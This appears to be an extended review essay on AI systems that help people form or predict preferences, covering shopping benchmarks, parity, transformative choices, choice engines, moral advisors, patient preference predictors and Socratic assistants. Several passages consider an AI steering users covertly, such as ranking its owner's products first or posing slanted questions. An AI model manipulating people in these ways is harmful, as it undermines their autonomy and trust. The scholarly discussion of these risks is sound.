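- *Credence features*, such as a choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, need a technical explanation.

Saracay and colleagues first tried the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after asking for examples and 75 percent after asking for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature drew the same response from everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to explain.

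The CoShop benchmark uses these simulated shoppers, with 100 for each of three catalogues. An agent gets up to five turns of conversation, each with one message from the user and one from the agent. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features she has learned to care about, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target. Saracay and colleagues tested five language models. The highest score was 56 percent, in the easiest catalogue.

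| Catalogue | Best model | Target among the five items | User picked the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | GPT-5.2 | 65% | 56% |
| Films | GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 46% |
| Books | GPT-4.1-mini | 21% | 20% |

The agents could search well enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent across the catalogues when given the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6 percent when it had to work with a CoPref user. The models asked many questions and showed many examples, but they never volunteered technical explanations, and their examples often repeated features the user already knew. GPT-5.2 ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average score rose from 36 to 46 percent. This suggests much of the failure came from poor teaching, which developers can probably fix. They have since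 released stronger models, so the scores are already out of date.

Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, but every CoShop conversation has a right answer, which is the item a real customer later bought or rated highly. In Villiger's terms these are easy choices, and the agent is helping someone reach an informed preference. The benchmark includes no user who could have come to want either of two pairs of boots. The sweater study also did not check whether participants still held their new preferences a week later. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark, includes some preferences that a user would be unlikely to have until a niche option comes up, and others on which she will accept less. Like CoShop, it starts from a product that suits the user.

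### When the options are on a par

Some choices have no best option, even for a person who knows everything relevant. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for this in *Hard Choices* (2017) with the example of a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. All that matters is which tastes better to her now.

1. She judges that the pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream is better than plain pie.
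3. Pie with whipped cream is still not better than the sorbet.
4. If plain pie and sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. Pie with cream isn't, so they are not equally good.
5. So the plain pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument. Chang thinks the desserts are still comparable, since a generous slice of pie clearly beats a thimbleful of sorbet. She says they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when the difference between them has some size but favours neither one. She expects this mostly where options are roughly as good as each other overall but in very different ways, as two careers can be.

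Other philosophers agree that such choices are hard but explain them differently. Some think one option is better but we don't know which, others that the options can't be compared, and others that "better" is too vague to settle the case. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang tries to rule out incomparability by imagining an artist who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him, and who improves little by little until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small step can turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much like the "proof" that removing single grains never destroys a heap.

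An assistant's designer doesn't need to settle whether two careers are on a par or incomparable, because in both cases neither is better and more data won't change that. It matters much more whether the person is merely ignorant, because then more data could reveal a better option. The small-improvement argument is a poor test for this. Suppose a student can't decide between medicine and philosophy, and a slightly higher salary for doctors doesn't settle it. That shows she isn't indifferent, but someone who didn't know which career suited her would react the same way. Chang replies that a diner has authority over how things taste to her, so she can't be ignorant in that way. Chang adds that people can be practically certain in some weightier cases too. Her reply is convincing for dessert, but an eighteen-year-old student knows much less about her life as a doctor than a diner knows about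 the pie she is eating, so an assistant should look for missing facts before it concludes that the options are on a par.

Suppose the facts don't settle the choice, and medicine and philosophy are on a par for her. Following Chang, Villiger says she can *drift* into one, choosing it without putting her will behind any of its features, or *commit* to one by putting her will behind a feature so that it counts for more. She might decide, for instance, to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, which gives her a reason to choose medicine that she didn't have before. If she only wants to drift, an AI system can pick an option at random. It can help her commit by talking through the options until such a reason occurs to her, or by producing a sentence in which she recognises one.

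Villiger accepts that if someone choosing between medicine and philosophy simply does what ChatGPT tells her, the machine is the author of her decision. But he argues that if she considers the text, finds a reason in it and adopts it, the reason becomes her own. This seems right, since people often take reasons from friends and novels. However, her approval protects her less from the system's influence than it would in an easy choice. Because neither career is better, she could sincerely adopt a good reason for either, and a system that writes three vivid paragraphs about medicine and one dull one about philosophy may determine her choice without saying anything false.

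Behavioural data makes such influence harder to spot. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts instead, she may switch between them as though she were indifferent. A system that learns from her choices will record a preference or indifference where she still had a decision to make. Villiger suggests that developers program systems to flag parity as likely when the values differ in kind, neither dominates and several explanations fit her behaviour equally well. He only sketches this proposal, and the last condition would also hold in many cases where the system has too little data.

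### When nobody can know beforehand

Choosing whether to have a child is hard for a different reason, according to the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone without children cannot know what being a parent is like for her until she is one. The experience may also change what she values, so that she comes to prefer a game night at home to the parties she enjoys now. Paul calls such experiences *transformative*. The person can't work out the expected value of becoming a parent beforehand, so she can't use standard decision theory to decide whether to have a child.

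Villiger concludes that AI cannot fill the gap, even by drawing on the experience of the millions of people who have already become parents. Villiger's paper considers at length an AI system that could find parents who used to resemble her and report how things went for them.

Part of his argument is about measurement. Decision theorists measure value on a scale with no natural zero or unit, so she can't interpret another parent's "40" unless two points on that parent's scale correspond to two on hers. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. The system can't rely on people's choices either, because those who became parents also didn't know what they were choosing.

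Villiger argues that personal data alone cannot reveal how a woman would value parenthood. Bioethicists have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and posts to estimate what treatment she would want if she could no longer say. A similar system could record how often a woman watches videos of babies, but to predict how she would value parenthood it would have to add a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. The prediction would then rest on other people's experience of parenthood or on her attitudes to other things, not on how she herself would value being a parent. She could also chat with a simulated version of herself as a mother, but Villiger doubts that this would teach her more than meeting a real mother who was once like her.

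These objections show that the predictions would be rough and second-hand, a weaker conclusion than Villiger draws. He accepts elsewhere that a rational choice can involve approximation and some mistaken beliefs. Any forecast about one person relies on a generalisation. A doctor's forecast of how a drug will affect a patient does too, and the patient can reasonably act on it. Some choices also reveal more than he suggests. Parents who decide to have a second child know what having one is like, so their decisions are evidence about what people want once they are parents.

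His remaining argument is stronger. Suppose the system correctly predicted that in five years she would be glad to have a child and would no longer miss her old life. She would still have to decide how much weight to give her future preferences against her present ones, and she can't learn that from data about other parents. The problem arises only where the two sets of preferences conflict. If the evidence suggested that she would regret having a child by both her present standards and those she would have as a parent, she would have a good reason not to have one. So data about similar people can settle some transformative choices and inform many others, but it can't settle those in which the experience creates the values that would justify choosing it.

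Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. This design suits the question because it follows the same people through the change, but people already expecting a baby may differ from those still deciding whether to have one.

### The values beneath a preference

People may sometimes build their preferences as they decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that they build them from values and reasons, and that AI developers are therefore wrong to treat preferences as the basic thing to serve, a view the paper calls "preferentist".

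Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the point that a preference ranks one option above another without recording why. The reasons behind it involve concepts such as health, honesty or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then *commensurates* the values by weighing them against one another in this situation, and then decides. If the insurance buyer decides that her doctor is worth 2,200 dollars a year, she does so at the second stage. Her choice of plan A doesn't show this, so the insurer cannot tell her from someone who chose A for its premium.

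The middle stage can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but a system that gives each option a single score would rank them anyway. People's preferences also change over time, sometimes because of poverty or addiction. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general-purpose assistant to follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have agreed on. They accept that learned preferences are good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will readily trade one value against another.

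A defender of preferences could model a person's values as separate features that together produce a score for each option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that using a single score still assumes the values can always be traded off, and that the score doesn't record why the person made the trade-off she did. The defender could also aim at informed preferences instead of present ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it gives no guidance when a person's values change without her becoming better informed.

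Her best reply is that a preference can come from deeper sources and still be the right thing to act on. A court, for example, carries out a jury's verdict even though the jury derives it from the evidence. Villiger notes that many economists go further and treat a person's preference ordering as primary, needing no further justification. Nor can values alone replace preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe values as broad orientations, such as security and benevolence, that guide choices without determining them. Two buyers may care equally about health and thrift and still choose different plans, so an assistant that inferred the "right" plan from their values would be weighing those values for them.

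This reply works once a person has reached a verdict. Before that, an assistant has no ranking to follow, and her reasons are the best guide to what it should ask or show her. It can also use them to recognise when an old ranking no longer applies, as when the buyer's doctor retires. Current training methods collect little information about people's reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises the standard approach for treating all human feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A rating that records only which of two answers someone preferred doesn't distinguish a view she has held for twenty years from one she formed while reading the answers.

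## AI that predicts or recommends what an informed person would choose

People who ask an assistant which car or insurance plan to buy usually want an answer, even if they have not worked out what they care about. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could often give them a better answer than they would reach alone. Philosophers and bioethicists have made similar proposals for moral and medical decisions. Each proposal relies on predicting what someone would choose if they knew more or reasoned better.

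### Choice engines

Sunstein calls his version a *choice engine*, an AI system that helps people choose by making up for missing information and behavioural bias. A user might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours, and the engine recommends a few.

Sunstein starts from the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who lack it. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing the graphic warnings. Reports on home energy use save households money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave people worse off overall. He wants help that reaches the people who need it and leaves the others alone.

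Much of that help would reduce *internalities*, the costs people impose on their future selves rather than on others. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Suppose two cars are identical except that one costs $2,000 more and will save $5,000 of fuel, in today's money. Those buyers would value the saving at only $800 to $1,950, so they would choose the cheaper car and end up $3,000 worse off.

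If a buyer didn't know the fuel costs, the engine can add them to the price. If she knew them but gave the future too little weight, which economists call *present bias*, the engine can rank the cars by their full cost and mark one "Best for you". The second correction is harder to justify because it assumes that her low weight on the future is a mistake. A buyer paying 30 percent interest on a credit card might do better to put the 2,000 dollars towards her debt. The evidence on car buyers is also mixed. Some studies find that they respond strongly to petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy doesn't change which car they buy. Sunstein accepts that present bias has to be demonstrated in each case.

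An engine can also steer people more or less forcefully:

- *Disclosure* gives people facts or a menu, such as the five-year fuel cost of each car.
- A *default* makes the choice unless the person objects, as when an employer enrols staff in a diversified retirement fund.
- *Obstacles* such as extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages make a bad option, like a fund with high fees, harder to choose.
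- A *mandate* removes the option.

Sunstein thinks mandates can be justified where a bias is widespread and expensive, but he calls them crude because people differ so much. He generally prefers engines that leave every option open. Engines could also account for harm to others, for example by adding $100 for each ton of carbon a car will emit. He suggests letting buyers see the ranking with and without that charge.

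He warns that an engine may have too little information about its user, that it may have biases of its own, and that its owner may use it to exploit people. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it listed ten techniques. He therefore wants governments to update consumer protection law for AI, restrict hidden fees and options clearly worse than others on offer, and check engines for deception and manipulation. He leaves open whether the designers should count as fiduciaries, who must by law act in their clients' interests. The question matters because an engine could comply with all the other rules and, among several plans that are about equally good, still rank its owner's first.

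### Whether an opt-out preserves autonomy

Sunstein repeats in *Liberal AI* (2026) that choice engines can preserve autonomy, since people remain free to reject the recommendation. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that an opt-out is not enough. It distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which requires setting your own standards for judging your options. An engine that decides which of a buyer's habits are biases and which are preferences may get her a better car while setting those standards for her. After years of following its advice, she may want whatever it recommends and believe that she has become more rational.

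Sunstein answers objections of this kind in *Nudging and choice architecture ethical considerations*, arguing that it is pointless to object to nudging as such because every way of presenting options influences people. This is true, as the website that sorts insurance plans by premium shows, but it doesn't justify any particular nudge. Personalisation, Sunstein's main reason for preferring engines to labels, also makes the steering harder to check. A shop shelf steers every customer in the same direction and anyone can look at it, but an engine that knows one buyer's weaknesses can steer her alone, and she cannot see what it would have shown someone else.

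People also use opt-outs less than the argument assumes. Inertia probably kept many employees in the automatic retirement plans that Beshears and colleagues studied. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that an engine's users agree with it.

An opt-out is valuable because a buyer who dislikes the recommended car can buy another. To preserve autonomy in the stronger sense, the engine would also have to let her see and change the standard it applies. Sunstein's idea of showing two rankings would help too. The engine could rank the cars once by the weight she gives to future costs and once by its corrected weight, then show her the difference in dollars between the two top-ranked cars. If she then accepts the correction, she has judged for herself that she was giving future costs too little weight.

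### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

For moral choices, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that users set the moral standards the AI applies. They point out that people often fall short of their own principles because they lack time or information. For instance, a shopper who cares about animals can't investigate every egg producer while shopping, so she may choose a box because it has a picture of a meadow on it.

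The artificial moral advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the facts at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who gives one verdict for everybody, the advisor gives conditional advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant".

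The user tells the AI her principles, or answers questions about particular cases so that it can work out rules for her. It then collects the facts that matter under those rules and ranks her options by how well they comply, but she makes the decision. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires could choose a version programmed with the help of Catholic experts.

Some of the AI's advice will surprise its user. For example, a utilitarian, who believes that people should do whatever has the best overall consequences, may learn that her principles require her to give away half her income. She could give that much, give only a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu consider such conflicts useful because they push people towards *reflective equilibrium*, in which their principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

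The advisor is most convincing when a person's principle is clear and she is missing only the facts, as in the egg example. But suppose the free-range farm underpays its workers. Consistency doesn't determine how much weight she should give the hens compared with the workers. If the software infers those weights from her earlier answers, it may be relying on a judgment she has never made.

The advisor would also serve principles other than the user's. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to build in filters so that, for example, it never recommends killing or stealing. They justify this by comparing it to liberal societies, which enforce a few basic rules and otherwise let people live by their own. That seems reasonable, but they also hope the advisor might move people towards more objective moral codes and "perhaps even" act as a persuader, and a user who asked only for help in following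 her own principles has not agreed to that.

### Predicting a better-informed judgement

A kidney surgeon told the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg about a 3 a.m. call. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes an AI system that would predict what he would have decided if he had been informed, rational and impartial.

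They would build it in four stages:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney and which should not, then edit the list and test it on new people.
2. Show each participant pairs of patients in which those features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may also choose to flip a coin.
3. Train a model on each person's choices until it predicts that person's choices in new cases.
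4. Correct the model for bias, ignorance and confusion.

In their early surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. They disagreed about whether criminal records and the number of dependents should count.

In the fourth and most ambitious stage, the researchers would reduce bias by leaving out the features that participants reject. A model might still discriminate through a related feature, such as a postal code that reveals race, so they would also compare how it treats otherwise similar black and white patients. To measure ignorance, they would give participants more information and see whose answers change. To detect confusion, they would vary whether participants see three, six or nine features of each patient.

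The idea has a precedent in American law. In 1972 Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Researchers later tested his claim by informing people about the death penalty, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that the results supported it.

Researchers can give real people the missing facts and record what they then say, which is an advantage over most philosophical accounts of idealised preferences. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also make a weaker claim than those accounts, treating the result as evidence about what is right and leaving the decision to the surgeon. If the model's prediction matches his judgement, he can be more confident, and if it differs, he has a reason to think again or call a colleague.

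Confusion is much harder to correct than ignorance. If a participant gives age more weight when she sees nine features than when she sees three, she may be overwhelmed, or she may reasonably think that age matters more given the additional features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these explanations are hard to tell apart, and they had not tested all their proposed corrections.

Later work raises doubts about the answers that would train such a model. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88 percent of the time for pairs that divided opinion. Answers were also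 less stable when people found a choice difficult, so the data are least reliable when a surgeon would most want help.

Some of that instability may come from people reconsidering their views. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum of features misses. A model that averages a person's answers treats a change of mind made for good reasons the same as a careless answer.

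A model should also indicate when people would rather not choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with human judgements in kidney allocation dilemmas. Further training on human answers increased agreement and made the models express indecision more often, but they were still wrong about when indecision was appropriate. A model could mislead a surgeon by confidently naming one patient when most people, including the surgeon when rested, would flip a coin.

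### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a patient who, unlike the surgeon, cannot disagree with a model. S, a 26-year-old married woman, has a cardiac arrest that leaves her in a persistent vegetative state, dependent on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

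Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, relatives should choose as the patient would if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. AI can help only with the factual question, which relatives find hard to answer. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives do only slightly better than chance at identifying what the patient would want.

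In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid for predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and then base the predictions on characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critiques such as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* object that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values, not those of people who resemble her.

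Earp and colleagues therefore propose the personalised predictor that Villiger discusses. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing and health records, and ideally on answers she gave to medical questions while she was well. The system would predict which treatment she would want, how involved she would want her family to be, and how certain she would be about both. It might predict that S would want to stay on the feeding tube even if most women like her would not.

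This is probably the best case for letting AI supply an answer. S can no longer reflect, so the system doesn't take over any thinking she could do herself, and someone will have to guess anyway. But few 26-year-olds write emails about feeding tubes, so the system would have to generalise from other people in the way Villiger objected to. Critics of the older predictor made much the same complaint about demographic data.

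A prediction can also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. The paper adds that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts those preferences better or worse than relatives do. In 2024 Earp and colleagues knew of no personalised predictor that anyone had built or tested. Researchers could test one by asking patients who can still speak what they want, then comparing their answers with guesses made by the system and by relatives, neither of which had access to the answers. Without such a test, a family has no good reason to let the system's prediction settle a disagreement.

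### How well AI predicts preferences

Better data exist on preferences about whole lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had written 28 basic stories, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it could not have learned them from published work.

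| Who is compared | Correlation | Approximate share of identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but not as well as that person's own answer from a month before. It did better than other people partly because it answers more consistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people chose as if at random about 30 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the model. They also estimate, with wide margins of error, that the model identified what the majority truly preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

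The majority's preference is less useful to an adviser with one client. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues found that, on average, 20 percent of people truly preferred the less popular story in a pair, so a system that always identified the majority's preference would still be wrong about one person in five.

Giving the model personal information did not make its predictions meaningfully better, though it should have helped. The researchers first supplied each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to topics such as money, work and risk. Neither step made a meaningful difference. This is discouraging for choice engines and personalised patient predictors, since both depend on telling people apart. But it is far from decisive, because eight answers reveal much less than years of emails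 or purchases, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of particular individuals.

### From stated answers to considered ones

All these figures measure success at predicting stated preferences. The typical respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each pair of lives, and about a quarter of the answers changed when people saw the same pair again. An adviser that aims at considered preferences needs to know what people would say after more thought.

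Predicting quick answers could still be a step towards predicting informed choices. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across many people, so a model that predicts the majority's answer may come closer than a person's own hurried answer to what she would say on a better day. Abdel Haq and colleagues also suggest that novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret may reveal more about what people value than their behaviour does, because temptation and inattention affect behaviour.

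But averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If most car buyers underrate future fuel costs, a model can predict their choices very well by giving those costs too little weight. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the models recover people's preferences or reproduce common biases.

In one of their results, GPT-5.4 traded income for extra years of life at a rate within 50 percent of the human rate when it answered at once. When it reasoned first, it valued those years more than twice as highly as people did, relative to income. Measured against the survey, reasoning made the model less accurate on this point. But people might also value extra years more after thinking about it for a week, in which case the reasoning model would have been closer to their considered preference. Nobody can tell from these data, because the researchers did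 not ask people to reflect and answer again.

To test directly whether a model can predict informed choices, researchers would record people's first answers, give them relevant facts and time to think, and then ask again. They would give the model only the first answers and see whether it could predict the second. The people who changed their minds would matter most, since a model that merely repeated first answers would get them wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's experiments with added information would provide part of this test.

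### Whether receiving answers weakens judgement

Even a perfectly accurate AI adviser might do harm if people stopped thinking for themselves. The Cosmos Institute essay takes this objection from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who believed that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. A buyer loses almost nothing by accepting one recommendation. But after ten years of accepting them, the essay argues, she may no longer have the judgement to know when to opt out, even if she is still free to do so. She would also be an easier target for a recommendation engine designed to exploit her.

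Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think these fears are overblown. They think the dangers can be reduced and that the benefit of making fewer moral mistakes would outweigh them. They compare their system to satellite navigation, which drivers sensibly trust over their own instincts. The comparison doesn't fully answer Mill, because a driver who never learns the streets still knows where she wants to go, while someone who relies on a moral adviser may get less practice at deciding what to aim for.

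The Cosmos Institute essay cites three studies from 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI assistants, but believed the assistants had made them faster. Fernandes and colleagues reported that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done with its help.

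Only the first of these studies measured how well people performed after they lost access to the AI, and it concerned school mathematics. The other two suggest that people may not notice how AI is affecting their work. None of the three tested whether relying on recommendations makes someone worse at weighing her own values, and the harm to judgement that Mill feared could take years to appear.

In the students' experiment, another group used a version of the software that gave hints designed by teachers instead of complete answers, and this group largely avoided the loss on the exam. This is evidence against a general decline, and it suggests that the damage depends on how much of the work the system does. *AI Moral Enhancement* similarly distinguishes machines whose moral verdicts people simply follow from assistants that keep the user active in the decision, though it warns that using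 such an assistant doesn't entirely remove the risk of disengagement.

The risk of losing skill also depends on the decision. Someone who buys a car every ten years has little skill to lose and much to gain from a correct calculation. A surgeon who regularly chooses between patients has more to lose, and his hospital relies on his judgement to catch the model's mistakes. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example, the surgeon decides which patient he would choose before consulting the model. A hospital could require this order and record both answers to see whether he disagrees with the model less often over time, and whether he is right when he disagrees.

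## AI that asks questions and leaves the answer to the person

Some philosophers want an AI assistant that asks a person what she thinks and why, then leaves her to find the answer herself. Unlike a surgeon who chooses a patient before seeing the model's choice, she would never receive a verdict from the AI. This keeps her in practice at thinking for herself, and it also makes sense when she has no settled preference for a system to predict. However, whoever chooses the questions may influence her answer.

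### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, raise two objections to the moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. First, the user never has to understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than she did before using it. Second, she may become less willing to question her values once software that seems reliable has based its advice on them.

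Their alternative follows Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own ideas. The user proposes a solution, the assistant looks for weaknesses and asks about them, and the user decides. Lara and Deckers give the assistant six tasks:

- *Facts*: check whether her judgement depends on a false claim.
- *Concepts*: point out words with several meanings, such as "person" or "guilt".
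- *Logic*: show her fallacies and contradictions in her argument.
- *Ethical plausibility*: tell her what the main ethical theories imply, and when her view departs sharply from common sense or the law.
- *Personal limitations*: use sensors to warn her that she is tired, hungry or somewhere too noisy to think.
- *Execution*: advise her on how to carry out what she has decided.

Suppose the shopper who cares about hens says free-range eggs are the right choice because they reduce suffering. The assistant might ask whether the farm workers' low pay also counts as suffering and, if so, why she has considered only the hens. She might reply that the workers can leave and the hens can't. She had not given that reason before, and she can use it the next time she decides without the assistant.

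Simpler programs had already done something similar. One was about the real case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted that his doctors stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time it asked the user whether the doctors should let Cowart die, then presented information that might make the user reconsider.

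Parts of the design fit badly with leaving the answer to the user. The sixth task is plainly advice, although it comes after the user has decided. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than a human discussion partner, especially if it has a personality like their own, and they think reasoning with it could influence people more than advice from anyone else. They welcome this because it might help people act on their conclusions. But the same trust would make the assistant very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate its users.

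### When a change of mind is one's own

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues more generally for AI that supports inquiry. He thinks that people who refuse AI help will struggle as their choices multiply, while people who let AI frame every choice will drift into what he calls "autocomplete for life". He wants a system that makes people more effective without replacing their priorities with someone else's.

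He argues that science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens. If one central system frames everybody's decisions, it applies a single model of how the world works, and people get fewer chances to discover where that model is wrong. His example is pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a final-salary pension, so it was sensible to accept the plan without much thought. When the rules changed, that habit put them at a disadvantage. Automatic enrolment in index funds may suit most employees now, but it could leave them just as unprepared for the next change.

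Koralus argues that someone else's question can change a person's mind and still leave the new view her own. He says that people aim for *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium, relative to a set of questions, if the person would still make it whichever of those questions she considered. She can't work through them all, but she should respond to one that arises. A question supports her autonomy if it helps her reach such a judgement, whether it came from her, a friend or a machine.

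He gives the example of a hurried man ordering dinner. The man usually picks fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would choose the same after thinking about his health and the delivery time. Then the delivery app shows him the question, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" Afraid of missing out, he orders the popular dish. The app has told him nothing false and removed no options, but its question has led him away from the choice he would make on reflection. Avoiding recommendations is therefore not enough to protect autonomy.

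This standard has an advantage over the idealised selves of full-information theories because it doesn't require anyone to know everything. It also doesn't assume that the person had a preference before the conversation began. But it depends heavily on which questions count. Koralus allows people to ignore some, such as whether an even nicer group of friends is dining at another table. He leaves the judgement about other questions to communities of people who care about the truth in a subject and tend to agree on what needs asking, even when they disagree about the answers. Such a community may exist for tax law or nutrition, but it is harder to say who would belong to one when a woman is deciding whether to have a child.

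### How questions can steer

Suppose the insurance buyer is still deciding whether keeping her doctor is worth 2,200 dollars a year. One assistant asks how long she has known the doctor and what it would be like to explain her medical history to a stranger. Another asks how often she saw the doctor last year and what else she could do with the money. Her choice might well depend on which assistant she talks to, even though all four questions are fair and none expresses an opinion.

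Both times, she would also feel that she had worked it out for herself. That makes questions potentially more dangerous than recommendations. A buyer who sees "Best for you" beside a plan knows that somebody is recommending it and can ask why, but thoughtful questions give her less reason to be suspicious.

Koralus compares his ideal system to a good philosophy tutor, and admits that the tutor's own view "will certainly guide" which questions the student faces. The tutor will make sure to raise the questions that this view answers best. Koralus replies that the student can answer them differently, and that whatever view she reaches will no longer depend on her having ignored them. This defence is good for tutors, whose students also read other philosophers and argue with one another, but weaker for one company's assistant, which might put the same slanted questions to millions of people who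 each see only their own conversation.

His proposed design partly addresses the problem. Users would own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and choose from competing sets of questions in a marketplace, offered by communities they want to join. People who actively chose their questions would be much harder to steer. But many would probably keep whatever questions came with the product, as people often do with defaults.

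In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, Lara (2021) accepts the objection that a person's values are not distinctly hers if the designer's values heavily directed the process. He would therefore program the assistant with standards of good reasoning, such as consistency and respect for facts, but no position on what is right. He would also require users to imagine how other people think and feel, which he considers neutral because someone can picture another person's pain without wanting to relieve it.

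Standards of reasoning alone are probably not enough to guide such an assistant. The review *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that checking for ethical plausibility already brings in some moral content. For example, Lara and Deckers suggest the question "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a slave-owning society, an assistant would have put that question mainly to people who opposed slavery. Imagining other people's feelings raises a similar problem, since the assistant has to suggest whose feelings to imagine. If it mentions the farm workers but not the hens, it influences the shopper's decision.

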